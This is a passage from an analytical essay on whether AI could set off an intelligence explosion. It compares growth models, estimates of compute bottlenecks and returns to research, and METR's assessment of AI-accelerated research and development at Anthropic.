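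In the model's projections, automation speeds up research as well as production, so more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in about 2060, though growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone.

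"Slow" is relative here. The blog Bayesian Investor notes in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. At that rate, the economy would double in less than six years. ARK's growth forecast for the late 2020s is only a little more than half as high.

### Why do the two models disagree so much?

When σ is below 1, the tasks that only humans can do set a ceiling on research. Tadepalli (2026) gives a formula for it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

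highest possible research output = output of humans alone × (1 / share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most fourfold, partly because the human researchers could all move to the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be a hundredfold. So a low σ doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how quickly the share of tasks that need humans shrinks, which is why Davidson and colleagues can include bottlenecks and still find an explosion.

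Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly object to their assumption about the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to an earlier draft, which projected that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Neither the critics nor Jones and Tonetti can point to a measured rate at which AI will take over tasks across the economy. Jones and Tonetti have past rates of automation, which are a sensible starting point for tractors and spreadsheets but may be a poor guide to a machine that learns new tasks without anyone redesigning it.

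Tadepalli tries to measure how fast AI is taking over AI research itself, using "time horizons" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that AI can take over every task shorter than its horizon, and estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling removes about 60% of the remaining human work. At that pace, AI would take over 92% of the remaining work each year.

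This looks too fast. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. Even that rapid change amounts to removing only about half of the remaining human work per year. One likely reason it isn't faster is that a company can't hand over a task that AI gets right only half the time.

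In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating on fixed chips with a fixed human staff only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and the computing power it needs to run also falls quickly enough. Otherwise, the same chips are spread over more and more work. He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing the computing power needed. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability.

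He concludes that running costs are the likelier obstacle, but that conclusion depends on the fast rate of takeover. Putting Anthropic's slower rate into the same formula reduces the 3.45 to about 1, which would make both conditions borderline. Five months at one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that the 3.45 leaves less margin than it appears to.

The models also differ on which tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that people have always done. Farmers once tilled with an ox and now use a satellite-guided tractor, but they still till. The assumption rules out redesigning a product to avoid a difficult task. Firms often manage this given enough time, so the model is probably too pessimistic about the long run. The assumption seems more reasonable over a few years, when the remaining tasks may be hard to avoid. As Jones puts it, computers invert matrices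 very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Does AI research run out of computing power?

AI companies use computing power both to run AI systems that do research and to test ideas. If testing is the bottleneck, a million of these systems would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their tests on.

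Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily companies substitute research staff for computing power. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, was 2.58, which implies that one can easily replace the other.

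But AI models also grew enormously, so a near-full-size experiment needed more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of such experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. The price of one experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had not switched from experiments to staff. Their new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

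The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, AI could set off an explosion on existing chips, provided the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, that can happen only if ideas get so much easier to find as AI improves that a fixed team of humans would have produced an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and research has long needed more and more people, which supports their view.

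Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle which estimate is right. They had figures for total staff, not researchers. They also assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of the computing used for research and development went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap is worrying because the study infers one quantity from the other. In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, a different way of pricing computing lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although they describe their results as similar under all the checks they tried.

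The answer probably depends most on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. AI might also get better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests, which would make computing less of a limit over time. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and call the evidence on computing limits mixed.

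Some software improvements may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work in which the efficiency of training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. A company that stopped adding chips would lose some of that progress. But researchers may have found improvements for large models because their employers were building large models. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for different improvements.

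### A return of 9% against a threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid some of these arguments by asking how much each improvement in AI adds to research, whatever the reason. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so doubling efficiency has taken about twice the effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15% per point.

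The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's best models have since gained 16 points, and its engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

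The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own productivity. If the engineers had really become twice as productive, the return would be only about 4% per point.

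The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling every year, but one of the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a return of 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the return was probably rising. The comparison therefore makes it hard to argue that a self-sustaining acceleration was obviously under way in mid-2026, but it doesn't show that one is far away.

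Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the other parts limit progress. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency doubles and then stops improving. A test by METR fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the cheap improvements quickly, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Human experts kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

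These papers are not fully independent of one another. Halperin, Whitfill and Wu co-authored Cunningham's paper, and Cunningham works at METR. If the framework the papers share is wrong, several of the estimates will be wrong.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

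This is good evidence that the feedback loop exists and is already strong enough to matter, but much weaker evidence that it can sustain itself. AI companies have kept adding staff and chips, so nobody has seen what would happen to the pace if they stopped. One doubling of the pace could also be a one-off gain, like the surge American factories got from electric motors in the 1920s. To tell the difference, METR would need to check whether the pace keeps rising over several generations of models, after allowing for the extra chips and staff.

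METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI can easily check its own work, so it may be a poor guide to progress on vaguer problems. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But that threshold also counts expected acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models.

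Engineers could feel four times as productive while models improve only twice as fast. The engineers might have overestimated how much AI was helping them. It is equally possible that coding sped up fourfold but experiments and training runs limited overall progress, as one would expect if these tasks are complements.

### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or helping companies make more chips. Developers can use better software almost immediately, although a large training run can still take three months or more. A better chip design helps only once a factory has made the chips, and Musk estimates that a new factory takes about five years to reach full production.

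If software can accelerate alone, the other two loops hardly affect when takeoff starts. Tadepalli lists central estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. If the number is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates on existing chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that for values of 1.2 to 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They assume that nothing else limits progress, including the supply of chips for experiments.

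Simultaneous progress matters most if the return is slightly below 1. Suppose the return is 0.83, as in chess, and twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 13%, so the acceleration dies out. The growth rate holds steady if chips double once for every five doublings of software, and rises if they double more often. Modest progress in chips can therefore sustain a software feedback loop that would have failed alone, which is about the best argument for caring whether the two advance together. But once software accelerates, the supply of chips has to accelerate with it, and factories can't increase production that fast.

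If experiments are a strict bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, software progress would depend on the supply of chips, whatever the return on research. Chip production would then be a better guide for forecasters than AI performance on coding tests. Better chip designs would help sooner than new factories, because existing factories could make the improved chips.

Most of these models use equations in which each improvement immediately starts to help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) instead accounts for the time each cycle of improvement takes. He describes a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after takes six months. If the time keeps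 halving, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a new generation of chips can never take less than six months, only four generations fit into those four years, and speed stays finite.

Ord's analysis still allows progress faster than any exponential, since each generation might bring a bigger jump than the one before. It rules out only infinite progress, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects. The six-year mark in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is therefore best read as the point at which their equations stop describing the world. Ord's point affects hardware forecasts most, because hardware's loops are the slowest. If chip production sets the pace, progress would come in large steps with long waits in between.

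A takeoff in software alone could start sooner and be very abrupt, but might stall once AI had used up the improvements available on existing chips. A takeoff that included chip design and production would take longer, and each new generation of chips could restart the software loop. This broader takeoff would also need a lot of money and public consent. Spending on chips can't outgrow the economy indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow faster too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

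Faster AI research might not raise economic growth much at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code, from the "broad" ones that most jobs need, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon. Weak links elsewhere in the economy, including physical work, would still limit growth, at least until robots could do that work and build more robots. Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even while they delay its benefits. An economy that depends on every link is easy to damage by breaking one, so someone could use AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system long before AI visibly affected GDP.
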